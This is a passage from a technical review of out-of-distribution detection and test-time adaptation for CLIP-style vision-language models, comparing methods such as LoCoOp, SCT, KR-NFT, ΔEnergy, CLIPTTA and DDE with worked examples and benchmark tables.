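| 16 | Neither | 29.47 | 93.10 | 71.43 |
| 16 | Classification only | 29.30 | 92.66 | 71.50 |
| 16 | Regularisation only | 28.94 | 92.62 | 71.90 |
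| 16 | Both | 26.47 | 93.37 | 71.77 |

With one image per class, weighting only the classification loss achieves almost the whole reduction in FPR95. This version weights the marked regions of difficult images as heavily as LoCoOp does, so its gain cannot come from relying less on unreliable regions. Weakening the classification loss on easy images may reduce overfitting instead. With 16 images per class, either weight alone lowers FPR95 only a little and using both lowers it much more, which fits Yu and colleagues' explanation better.

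The formula also doesn't specify whether the weights are treated as constants when SCT computes the gradient. If they aren't, the second term, −λpH, falls as p rises, so minimising it raises the true class's probability, as the classification loss does. At p = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and H = 5, this term would raise the true class's logit with a gradient of 0.09, compared with about 0.02 from the weighted classification loss. Part of SCT's effect would then come from extra classification training.

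SCT also improved on LoCoOp in an independent test, but by less. With 16 images per class, Yu and colleagues found that SCT's FPR95 was 3.0 points lower than LoCoOp's, with standard deviations below 0.4. In Sayem and Ibrahim's comparison, it was only 1.8 points lower, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points for SCT, and AUROC hardly changed.

The weighting can also improve other detectors without extra computation per training step. Yu and colleagues combined an SCT-trained prompt with NegLabel's dictionary words, and FPR95 fell from 25.40% to 22.34%. Applying the weights to ID-like with 16 images lowered its FPR95 from 32.12% to 26.17%, but also lowered AUROC from 92.14% to 91.44%. Cai and colleagues use the same weights in Mambo.

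SCT does not solve the problem of closely related classes. On the harder test with 10 known classes and 20 unknown ones, Yu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 28.20% for LoCoOp and 25.10% for SCT, both far worse than the 5.00% published for untrained MCM.

### Measuring the conflict directly

In *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the gradients of the classification loss and a regulariser in CLIP prompt tuning. The regulariser keeps the learned text features close to CLIP's original ones, so that the prompt still works for classes outside the training set. It doesn't use backgrounds or reject unknown classes. They started from prompts trained with CoOp or the related method KgCoOp on each of four datasets. After further training with both losses, the gradients conflicted in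 all eight cases.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because Marouf and colleagues measured the angle at the end of training. When training minimises L₁ + λL₂, it converges where the combined gradient is zero, so the gradient of L₁ equals −λ times the gradient of L₂. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in opposite directions. Marouf and colleagues also trained with a third loss, so this holds only approximately for their result. But almost any two losses with different minima would conflict at this point, and the same applies to LoCoOp. Measuring the angle throughout training would show whether conflict also slows progress earlier.

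Marouf and colleagues use the same relation to prove that, to first order, no small change to the prompt at such a resting point can lower both losses at once. Changing λ only selects a different compromise between them. For example, suppose the context is a single number v, the classification loss is v² and the regularisation loss is (v − 1)². The total loss, v² + λ(v − 1)², is lowest at v = λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 0.25 and 0.5 for λ = 1.

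Projection doesn't remove this limit. In the one-number example, the gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1, so GaCoOp's projection reduces G_i to zero, and training that starts at v = 0.6 stays there. With 8,192 numbers, it is usually still possible to improve classification without raising L_ood. But GaCoOp also stops once the gradients are exactly opposed, and where this happens depends partly on where training began.

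Marouf and colleagues instead train a separate prompt for each aim. A further loss keeps every mixture of the two prompts' text features accurate on the training classes. At test time, they mix the features once, so prediction takes no more compute than with one prompt. The prompt trained for classification gets a weight of 0.2. Compared with the single-prompt method they built on, their method raised the average harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and new classes by 0.78 points when starting from CoOp and 0.33 when starting from KgCoOp. None of seven single-prompt variants did clearly better than adjusting λ.

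These tests measure how well CLIP classifies new classes once the user adds their names to the list. A detector must reject classes that are not on the list, so the gains may not carry over to detection. One could train separate prompts with L_coop and L_ood and mix their text features in the same way. However, L_ood alone would be a poor objective, because a prompt that gave every class the same text feature would minimise it. The prompt trained with L_ood would need another loss to keep the text features of different classes distinct.

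## When shifted known classes and unknown classes arrive together

The goals of classifying and rejecting also pull against each other when a system is in use. Suppose the known classes are beagle, boxer and pug, and two images arrive: a pencil sketch of a boxer and a sharp photograph of a dalmatian. The system should accept the sketch and reject the dalmatian, but CLIP's similarities could easily suggest the opposite:

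| Image | Beagle | Boxer | Pug | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a boxer | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.3468 |
| Sketch of a boxer | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.3389 |
| Photograph of a dalmatian | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.3434 |

MCM scores an image by its highest softmax probability at temperature 1. The drawing style lowers the sketch's similarity to "boxer", while the dalmatian looks quite like a beagle. A threshold of 0.345 rejects both images, 0.335 accepts both, and 0.340 accepts only the dalmatian. No threshold accepts only the sketch, because the dalmatian scores higher. Accepting the sketch and rejecting the dalmatian requires other evidence, such as a description that fits the dalmatian better, or earlier images that show what the known classes look like as sketches.

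### Close unknowns and contaminated test sets

Unknown classes that resemble the known ones are hard to detect even when the known images are ordinary photographs. In *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors with ImageNet's classes as the known classes. The unknown classes came from SSB-hard and NINCO, which are near-OOD sets in OpenOOD, and from OpenImage-O, which is a far-OOD set.

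The first two detectors were MCM and LoCoOp. The third, GOOD, trains LoCoOp's prompt but penalises changes to CLIP's original logits. If u is untrained CLIP's confidence in its top class, the loss for an image is

(1 − u) L_LoCoOp + 0.3 u · (average absolute change in the logits)

The prompt has to reproduce CLIP's logits where CLIP is confident, while the labels have more influence where it is unsure. This also preserves CLIP's confident mistakes, because u does not depend on whether the prediction is right.

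| OOD set | MCM, FPR95 (%) | LoCoOp, FPR95 (%) | GOOD, FPR95 (%) | MCM, AUROC (%) | LoCoOp, AUROC (%) | GOOD, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 88.77 | 90.27 | 88.78 | 64.41 | 63.16 | 64.41 |
| NINCO | 79.24 | 82.54 | 79.19 | 74.10 | 69.19 | 74.10 |
| OpenImage-O | 41.42 | 45.12 | 41.43 | 91.84 | 90.73 | 91.84 |

On SSB-hard, MCM accepts nearly nine in ten unknown images, which is not much better than the 95% that random scores would give. GOOD recovers the performance that LoCoOp loses but does not improve on MCM. Its AUROC matches MCM's to two decimal places on all three sets, so training seems to have left CLIP's scores almost unchanged on these images.

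GOOD improves detection on the four usual OOD sets. With one image per class and the GL-MCM score, its FPR95 was 31.22%, compared with 34.57% for LoCoOp. With 16 images per class, the difference shrank to 0.6 points, and GOOD's classification accuracy was 1.1 points lower. Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error on new data, which grows with the training loss and with the model's distance from the original CLIP. That distance is zero before fine-tuning, and the bound doesn't determine how much of it to accept in exchange for a lower training loss.

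Some apparent errors on older OOD sets may be correct decisions. An OOD set is contaminated if some of its images show a known class. For example, a photograph filed under "living room" might include a pug on the sofa. Pug is an ImageNet class, so it is reasonable for a detector to accept the image, but this counts as a mistake in the test. If 10% of an OOD set shows known classes and a detector accepts 95% of those images, its FPR95 is 9.5% even if it rejects every other image. Contamination is especially unfair to detectors such as GL-MCM, which look for a known object in any part of the image.

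Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced NINCO in 2023 to avoid this problem, so contamination probably does not explain the poor results on it. Contamination is also probably uncommon in iNaturalist, where NegLabel's FPR95 is only 1.91%. If more than about 2% of the images in that set clearly showed known classes, NegLabel would probably have accepted more of them.

### Moving a tuned detector to new classes and styles

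A user may tune a detector on ImageNet photographs and later apply it to sketches or to a different list of classes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that many tuned detectors do worse than untrained ones in these cases. Their method, KR-NFT, starts from NegLabel, which compares each image with the known classes and 10,000 distant "negative" words. KR-NFT adjusts the resulting text features directly:

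c′ = normalise(α ⊙ c + β)

Here c is the original text feature, α rescales each of its 512 numbers, and β shifts them. The known classes share one pair of α and β, and the negative words share another. A small network also makes small adjustments to both pairs for each test image. The text encoder doesn't have to run again, so KR-NFT takes 21.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 936 for a version with image-dependent negative prompts.

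Training uses four labelled images per class and many crops of each. One loss matches the object crops to their class and moves them away from the negative words. A second loss moves background crops away from the known classes. The third is the knowledge regularisation:

100 × average of (1 − cos(c, c′)) over all text features

If every text feature turned by 8 degrees, this term would add about 1 to the loss, so training can make only small changes.

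The table shows FPR95 (%) for ImageNet photographs and four shifted versions of the known classes. LAPT is an earlier tuned detector.

| Detector | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, untrained | 43.93 | 70.13 | 80.88 | 76.72 | 55.61 |
| NegLabel, untrained | 25.40 | 27.42 | 43.23 | 20.63 | 29.77 |
| LoCoOp | 36.95 | 73.35 | 77.64 | 89.14 | 62.48 |
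| LAPT | 23.40 | 51.87 | 51.47 | 47.42 | 28.84 |
| KR-NFT | 22.79 | 24.81 | 38.46 | 20.12 | 29.13 |

On sketches, MCM's FPR95 rises by 26 points and NegLabel's by only 2. MCM relies on the top class's lead over the other known classes, which may shrink when the image is a sketch. NegLabel can still recognize a sketched dog as a known class if the sketch resembles dogs more than meadows or teapots.

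These results apply when the user resets the threshold for each kind of image. A user who keeps the threshold chosen for photographs would probably reject many sketches.

KR-NFT has an average FPR95 of 28.13% on the four shifted sets, 16.8 points below LAPT but only 2.1 below untrained NegLabel. Its lead over NegLabel is smaller on new classes. After tuning on ImageNet, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the known classes with those of six other datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs, and four fine-grained datasets. FPR95 averaged 34.99% for KR-NFT, 35.82% for NegLabel and 52.21% for LoCoOp.

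KR-NFT needs regularisation to transfer safely from ImageNet to other datasets. On CIFAR-10, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 12.15%. Adjusting the text features without regularisation raised it to 26.08%, or to 20.43% when the adjustment depended on the image. Adding regularisation lowered it to 11.86%, and using separate adjustments for known classes and negative words lowered it to 11.41%. However, regularisation weakens detection on ImageNet itself, raising KR-NFT's FPR95 from 19.08% to 22.79%.

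KR-NFT hardly helps with close unknowns. On OpenOOD's near group, its FPR95 was 67.24%, compared with 68.18% for NegLabel.

### New styles and close unknowns together

NegLabel's strong results on sketches depend on the unknown images being quite different from the known classes. *△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by treating 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the other 60% as unknown. It tested the known classes first with ordinary photographs, then with images from the four natural shifts.

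| Untrained score | Ordinary known images, FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Shifted known images, FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 77.31 | 75.73 | 82.81 | 67.38 |
| MCM | 53.34 | 85.81 | 70.30 | 75.66 |
| Highest softmax probability (MSP) | 51.72 | 85.64 | 69.20 | 78.64 |
| ODIN | 51.71 | 85.61 | 61.25 | 77.10 |
| ΔEnergy | 46.40 | 87.10 | 67.16 | 78.68 |

NegLabel now does worse than MCM, even on ordinary photographs. Its negative labels are words far in meaning from the known classes, so they help distinguish a sketch of a boxer dog from a meadow but not from a dalmatian. ODIN, an older method that changes the softmax temperature and slightly perturbs the image, has the lowest FPR95 on shifted images. ΔEnergy has the highest AUROC on those images, but MSP is within 0.04 points.

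ΔEnergy is computed from the energy, −log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ), where sⱼ is the similarity to class j and τ is 0.01. It sets the highest similarity to zero and measures how much the energy rises. It then does the same for the second-highest similarity and averages the two increases.

The formula shows why ΔEnergy behaves so much like MSP. Setting a similarity of 0.25 to zero reduces its exponential from e²⁵ to 1, which practically removes that class from the sum. If the class had probability p, a share of 1 − p remains. With p₁ and p₂ as the two highest probabilities,

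ΔEnergy ≈ −½ [log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂)]

The second term helps images whose probability is split between two known classes. An image with probabilities of 0.49 for beagle and 0.49 for boxer scores 0.67. An image with 0.60 for its top class and 0.05 for the next scores 0.48, although MSP would rank this second image higher. But ΔEnergy doesn't solve the opening example, where the sketch scores 0.99 and the dalmatian 1.53.

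Zhu, Yang and colleagues support ΔEnergy with two theorems. According to the first, a known image scores higher than an unknown one if its highest similarity is also higher. The opening example doesn't meet this condition, and the condition isn't sufficient. A known image with similarities of 0.300, 0.285 and 0.200 scores 0.95, while an unknown one with 0.250, 0.200 and 0.200 scores 2.16. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption about the other similarities.

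The second theorem guarantees that ΔEnergy's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if the top similarity is at most τ log 2. At the temperature used in the experiments, this limit is 0.007, far below CLIP's usual similarities, so the support for ΔEnergy comes from its experimental results.

The same paper introduces EBM, a loss for learning prompts. During training, EBM keeps only the parts of each image vector that contribute most to its match with the top class, then adjusts the prompt to lower the energy of this reduced vector. This is meant to make the classifier rely on features that persist when the style changes. With 16 images per class, EBM had 63.28% accuracy on shifted images and an AUROC of 81.90%, compared with 61.36% and 72.94% for CoOp.

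Part of EBM's lead in AUROC comes from the score, because CoOp used MCM and EBM used ΔEnergy. A second test, with known classes from two collections of mixed image styles, is a fairer comparison because it also includes EBM with MCM. Average FPR95 was 24.0% for CoOp, 22.2% for EBM with MCM and 21.0% for EBM with ΔEnergy, so the loss and the score both seem to help a little.

### Detection as images change over time

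Known classes can also change gradually, for example when new laptop models replace old ones. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) tested detectors on CLEAR10 and CLEAR100, which divide images into ten time periods, and on CORe50, which has ten recording sessions with different backgrounds and lighting.

T-QPM assumes that every test image comes with a caption. It combines four scores:

- how well the image matches the known class names
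- how closely its predicted probabilities match those typical of a known class in the current period
- how well the caption matches the class names
- how closely the caption's probabilities match those typical of the current period

T-QPM adds the first two terms and subtracts the last two, with weights. The subtraction is meant to catch unknown images whose captions sound like a known class, but it also penalises a photograph of a boxer with the accurate caption "a boxer on a lawn". T-QPM keeps the threshold it set in the first period, but it needs new labelled images in each period to update the typical probabilities and two of the weights.

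With CLEAR100's classes as known and COCO as the OOD set, T-QPM's FPR95 rose from 17.42% in the second period to 20.51% in the eighth. The FPR95 of DPM, the method T-QPM extends, rose from 41.53% to 46.73%. T-QPM therefore seems more accurate and slightly more stable, but the comparison is uneven because only T-QPM uses captions. If the captions of the known and unknown images came from different sources, T-QPM could also separate the images by differences in how the captions were written.

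Several of the published numbers are hard to trust. On CLEAR100, MCM's FPR95 worsens by exactly 8.2 points on each of the five OOD sets, and LoCoOp's by exactly 6.0. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such uniform changes. T-QPM's FPR95 for the second period is 17.42% in the main comparison but 10.28% in the tests of its settings, although both use the same encoder and datasets.

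The ablation results also appear inconsistent with the formulas. Naiknaware and Sekeh state that training changes only the two weights, but their classification loss contains neither weight, so it cannot affect them. Yet removing this loss lowers the reported AUROC from 97.81% to 93.01%, so the tested system must differ from the one in the formulas.

### Entropy minimisation on a mixed stream

Unlike a fixed detector, an adaptation method can get worse as unknown images arrive, because it learns from them too. Suppose the dalmatian gets probabilities of 0.6 for beagle, 0.3 for boxer and 0.1 for pug. A step that lowers entropy pushes the beagle logit up by 0.23 and the boxer and pug logits down by 0.09 and 0.14. The dalmatian now looks more like a confidently recognised beagle. If the method keeps the change, later unknown images may also look more like known classes.

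Cao and colleagues proposed noisy test-time adaptation in 2025 to study this problem. Images of known and unknown classes arrive in one stream, and the system must reject the unknown ones and classify the rest as they come. The two main measures are the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly (a) and the share of unknown images that it rejects (b). Their harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), is low if either is low.

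Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared methods in this setting in *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*. With ImageNet's classes as known and iNaturalist supplying the unknown images, CLIP without adaptation rejected 86.53% of the unknown images. Tent, which keeps its changes from one image to the next, rejected only 35.74%, while TPT, which resets after each image, rejected 88.93%. This suggests that keeping the changes causes much of the drop in rejection. The episodic methods in Sheng and colleagues' tests, which also reset after each image, lowered AUROC by only a few points.

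The damage depends strongly on the stream and the settings. In *CLIPTTA*, Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) used batches of 128 ImageNet images and 128 unknown images from Places, and took ten steps on each batch. Tent reduced classification accuracy from CLIP's 66.7% to 12.4%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also used a stream with ImageNet and Places, but found that Tent classified slightly more known images correctly than CLIP did, 55.76% against 53.35%. Their measure also counts a rejected known image as an error, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

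### CLIPTTA's contrastive loss

CLIPTTA updates the same normalisation layers as Tent but replaces Tent's loss with one closer to the loss CLIP was originally trained with. It pairs each image in the batch with the caption of its predicted class. It then computes the probability that each image matches each caption in the batch and lowers the entropy of those probabilities.

The number of times a class appears matters here. If CLIP predicts "boxer" for three images and "pug" for one, the batch has three identical boxer captions and one pug caption. Let N_k be the number of captions for class k and P_k the total probability that an image gives to them. The loss for that image is

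−Σ_k P_k log P_k + Σ_k P_k log N_k

The first term rewards a confident choice of class, as Tent's loss does. The second penalises probability on classes that are common in the batch. If CLIP predicts the same class for every image, P is 1 for that class and the loss is log N whatever the image vectors are, so the gradient is zero and the loss cannot make the collapse worse.

With two classes, the loss still pushes each image towards the class that CLIP already prefers, but with a different strength from Tent's. In the batch with three boxer captions and one pug caption, an image with ordinary probabilities of 0.9 for boxer and 0.1 for pug is pushed 0.38 times as strongly as it would be by Tent. With the probabilities reversed, it is pushed 2.1 times as strongly, so the rarer class gets some protection from the more common one.

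Lafon and colleagues argue that an image can also move towards a class other than its predicted one, with help from similar images in the batch. This cannot happen with two classes, but it may with more.

The full CLIPTTA method also rewards variety across the batch and reuses confident images from earlier batches. On ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.1%, while Tent lowered it to 17.6%. The contrastive loss alone reached 40.3%. On ImageNet's natural shifts, CLIPTTA averaged 63.4%, below TDA's 65.0%.

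For streams with unknown classes, CLIPTTA adds a separation term called outlier contrastive exposure. Let sᵢ be image i's highest class probability and α a learned threshold. Each image gets the weight wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(α − sᵢ)), which is above one half if its score is above α. The loss is

−(μ_known − μ_unknown)²

where μ_known is the average score weighted by wᵢ, and μ_unknown is the average weighted by 1 − wᵢ. Lowering the loss widens the gap between the two averages.

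The division between the groups is soft, so each image counts toward both groups' averages. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6, the images have weights of 0.57 and 0.43 in one group and the reverse in the other, which gives averages of 0.64 and 0.56. A step that widens the gap between these averages raises the higher score and lowers the other.

The next table gives the results for the batches of ImageNet and Places images. UniEnt also tries to separate the two groups, then lowers prediction entropy on images it classifies as known and raises it on the rest.

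| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.7 | 90.1 | 43.8 |
| Tent | 12.4 | 49.9 | 89.4 |
| SAR | 58.8 | 62.0 | 75.7 |
| TDA | 66.8 | 82.1 | 59.8 |
| UniEnt | 65.2 | 95.4 | 17.1 |
| CLIPTTA | 67.6 | 93.5 | 25.7 |
| CLIPTTA with the separation term | 67.6 | 97.7 | 9.7 |

TDA keeps its accuracy but becomes worse at detecting unknown classes. Its cache stores unknown images under known classes, which probably raises the scores of similar unknown images that arrive later. CLIPTTA's separation loss improves detection without reducing accuracy. This is encouraging because it should conflict with the adaptation loss on unknown images, where the adaptation loss raises confidence and the separation loss lowers it. CLIPTTA adds the two losses without using gradient projection.

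However, the test suits the separation term because half of each batch is unknown, and the unknown images are scenes, which look different from most ImageNet objects. The term always favors a wider gap between scores, so in a stream with no unknown images it would still lower the scores of some known ones. When an unknown image already scores higher than a known one, the term can also make the error larger. At CLIP's usual temperature, the sketch in the opening example has a top probability of 0.84 and the dalmatian 0.95. With a threshold of 0.90, the term lowers the sketch's score and raises the dalmatian's.

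### Learning what the unknown images look like

A system can also use rejected images to recognise similar ones later. NegLabel's list of negative words stays fixed, whatever images arrive. AdaNeg instead keeps a memory of test images and uses it to build reference vectors for the unknown classes, updating the vectors as more images arrive. OODD does something similar with a changing dictionary of images. AdaND, Cao and colleagues' method, trains a separate detector on selected test images and leaves CLIP's classifier unchanged, so mistakes in the detector cannot damage the classifier.

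Dual distribution estimation, or DDE, is a newer method by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues that takes no gradient steps. It handles each batch in four steps:

1. It computes NegLabel's score for each image. Images with a score of at least 0.75 go into a positive cache and those below 0.25 into a negative cache. Each cache holds up to 1,000 images.
2. It updates two Gaussians for each known class k, using the confidently accepted images. One describes images for which k was CLIP's top prediction, and the other describes images for which k came second.
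3. It keeps the 500 negative words that best distinguish the negative cache from the positive one.
4. It computes the scores again with these words and chooses a threshold that divides the scores into two compact groups.

In step 2, DDE uses a photograph of a boxer that CLIP nearly mistook for a pug to help define what a pug is not. For each class, DDE adds the first Gaussian's score to CLIP's logit and subtracts half of the second Gaussian's score. It gives these scores full weight after 200 images, when most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot have appeared yet. Reaching full weight this early seems to matter little, since making the weight grow ten times more slowly lowered the harmonic mean by only 0.3 points.

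Step 3 scores each word by its average probability on the negative cache minus its average probability on the positive cache. If "meadow" averages 0.20 on rejected images and 0.01 on accepted ones, its score is 0.19. A word that matches both groups equally scores zero and drops out. DDE can select only from NegLabel's candidates, so it cannot add a word missing from that list, such as "wolf".

For step 4, suppose the scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If they are split between 0.85 and 0.30, the variances within the two groups sum to 0.008. Moving 0.30 into the upper group raises the sum to 0.071, so DDE chooses the first split. The rule splits the scores even if every image belongs to a known class, so it relies on the stream containing both known and unknown classes.

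The table shows averages over streams with the four usual OOD sets. "Correct" is the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and "rejected" is the share of unknown images that it rejects.

| Method | ImageNet, correct (%) | ImageNet, rejected (%) | Harmonic mean (%) | Sketches, correct (%) | Sketches, rejected (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
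| CLIP | 53.38 | 82.38 | 64.77 | 33.41 | 79.33 | 47.01 |
| Tent | 53.67 | 64.05 | 57.66 | 35.07 | 58.91 | 43.11 |
| TPT | 51.85 | 84.48 | 64.25 | 31.50 | 81.95 | 45.50 |
| OODD | 59.83 | 86.78 | 70.65 | 37.68 | 86.69 | 52.04 |
| AdaNeg | 61.48 | 90.26 | 73.06 | 39.73 | 93.54 | 55.75 |
| AdaND | 62.24 | 88.67 | 73.09 | 39.78 | 83.15 | 53.77 |
| DDE | 65.55 | 92.94 | 76.79 | 42.17 | 92.19 | 57.83 |

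Much of CLIP's low accuracy comes from rejecting known images. Without rejection, its accuracy on ImageNet is 66.62%. OODD, AdaNeg, AdaND and DDE recover a good part of the lost accuracy while rejecting more unknown images. On sketches, AdaNeg rejects slightly more unknown images than DDE but classifies fewer known ones correctly.

In the sketch streams, the unknown images are photographs, so a method that learns from the stream could separate known from unknown images partly by style, accepting drawings and rejecting photographs. That would work well in this test but not in a stream that also contained sketches of unknown classes, such as dalmatians.

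Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added DDE's parts one at a time, using SUN as the OOD set. The first kind of Gaussian raised the harmonic mean from 65.30% to 72.77%, the second kind raised it to 73.52%, selecting negative words raised it to 76.82%, and the adaptive threshold raised it to 78.00%. Keeping 1,000 negative words instead of 500 lowered the result to 71.28%, and for the fine-grained datasets they kept only 100. A user without labelled unknown images would have no obvious way to choose how many words to keep.

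In the usual detection test, DDE's average FPR95 was 9.80%, compared with 16.00% for AdaND, 18.92% for AdaNeg and 25.40% for NegLabel. DDE, AdaND and AdaNeg had an advantage over NegLabel because they learned from the unlabelled test images, including images from unknown classes.

### How an early mistake feeds itself

Methods that learn from rejected images depend on those images belonging to unknown classes. Suppose a sketch of a boxer, a known class, has a similarity of 0.25 to "boxer" and 0.265 to the negative word "drawing". If the other words match poorly, its NegLabel score at temperature 0.01 is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 0.18, so DDE puts the sketch in the negative cache. After a few more sketches like this, "drawing" looks like a good sign of an unknown class, so DDE keeps the word, rejects further sketches and adds them to the same cache.

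The opposite mistake, accepting an unknown image as a known class, can also lead to more mistakes, much as in TDA's cache. Storing a dalmatian as a beagle shifts the beagle Gaussian towards dalmatians, although DDE can still reject the next dalmatian if it matches a negative word.

DDE's main safeguard is the gap between its two cache thresholds. An image with a score of 0.5 enters neither cache, so it cannot influence later decisions through them. The gap does not keep out confident mistakes, such as the sketch with a score of 0.18. CLIPTTA's memory of confident images has the same weakness. DDE also always uses CLIP's original logits when classifying, which limits how far the Gaussians can move a prediction. AdaND's separate detector protects the classifier but could still learn to reject sketches.

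These guards worked well in Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' tests with ImageNet and SUN. When they raised the noise rate from 0.1 to 0.7, DDE's harmonic mean fell only from 78.00% to 76.87%, and its performance stayed steady throughout the stream. However, SUN's scenes are fairly easy to distinguish from most ImageNet objects, so DDE probably made few confident mistakes early on. A stream of unknowns closer to the known classes, such as unlisted dog breeds, would be a much harder test.
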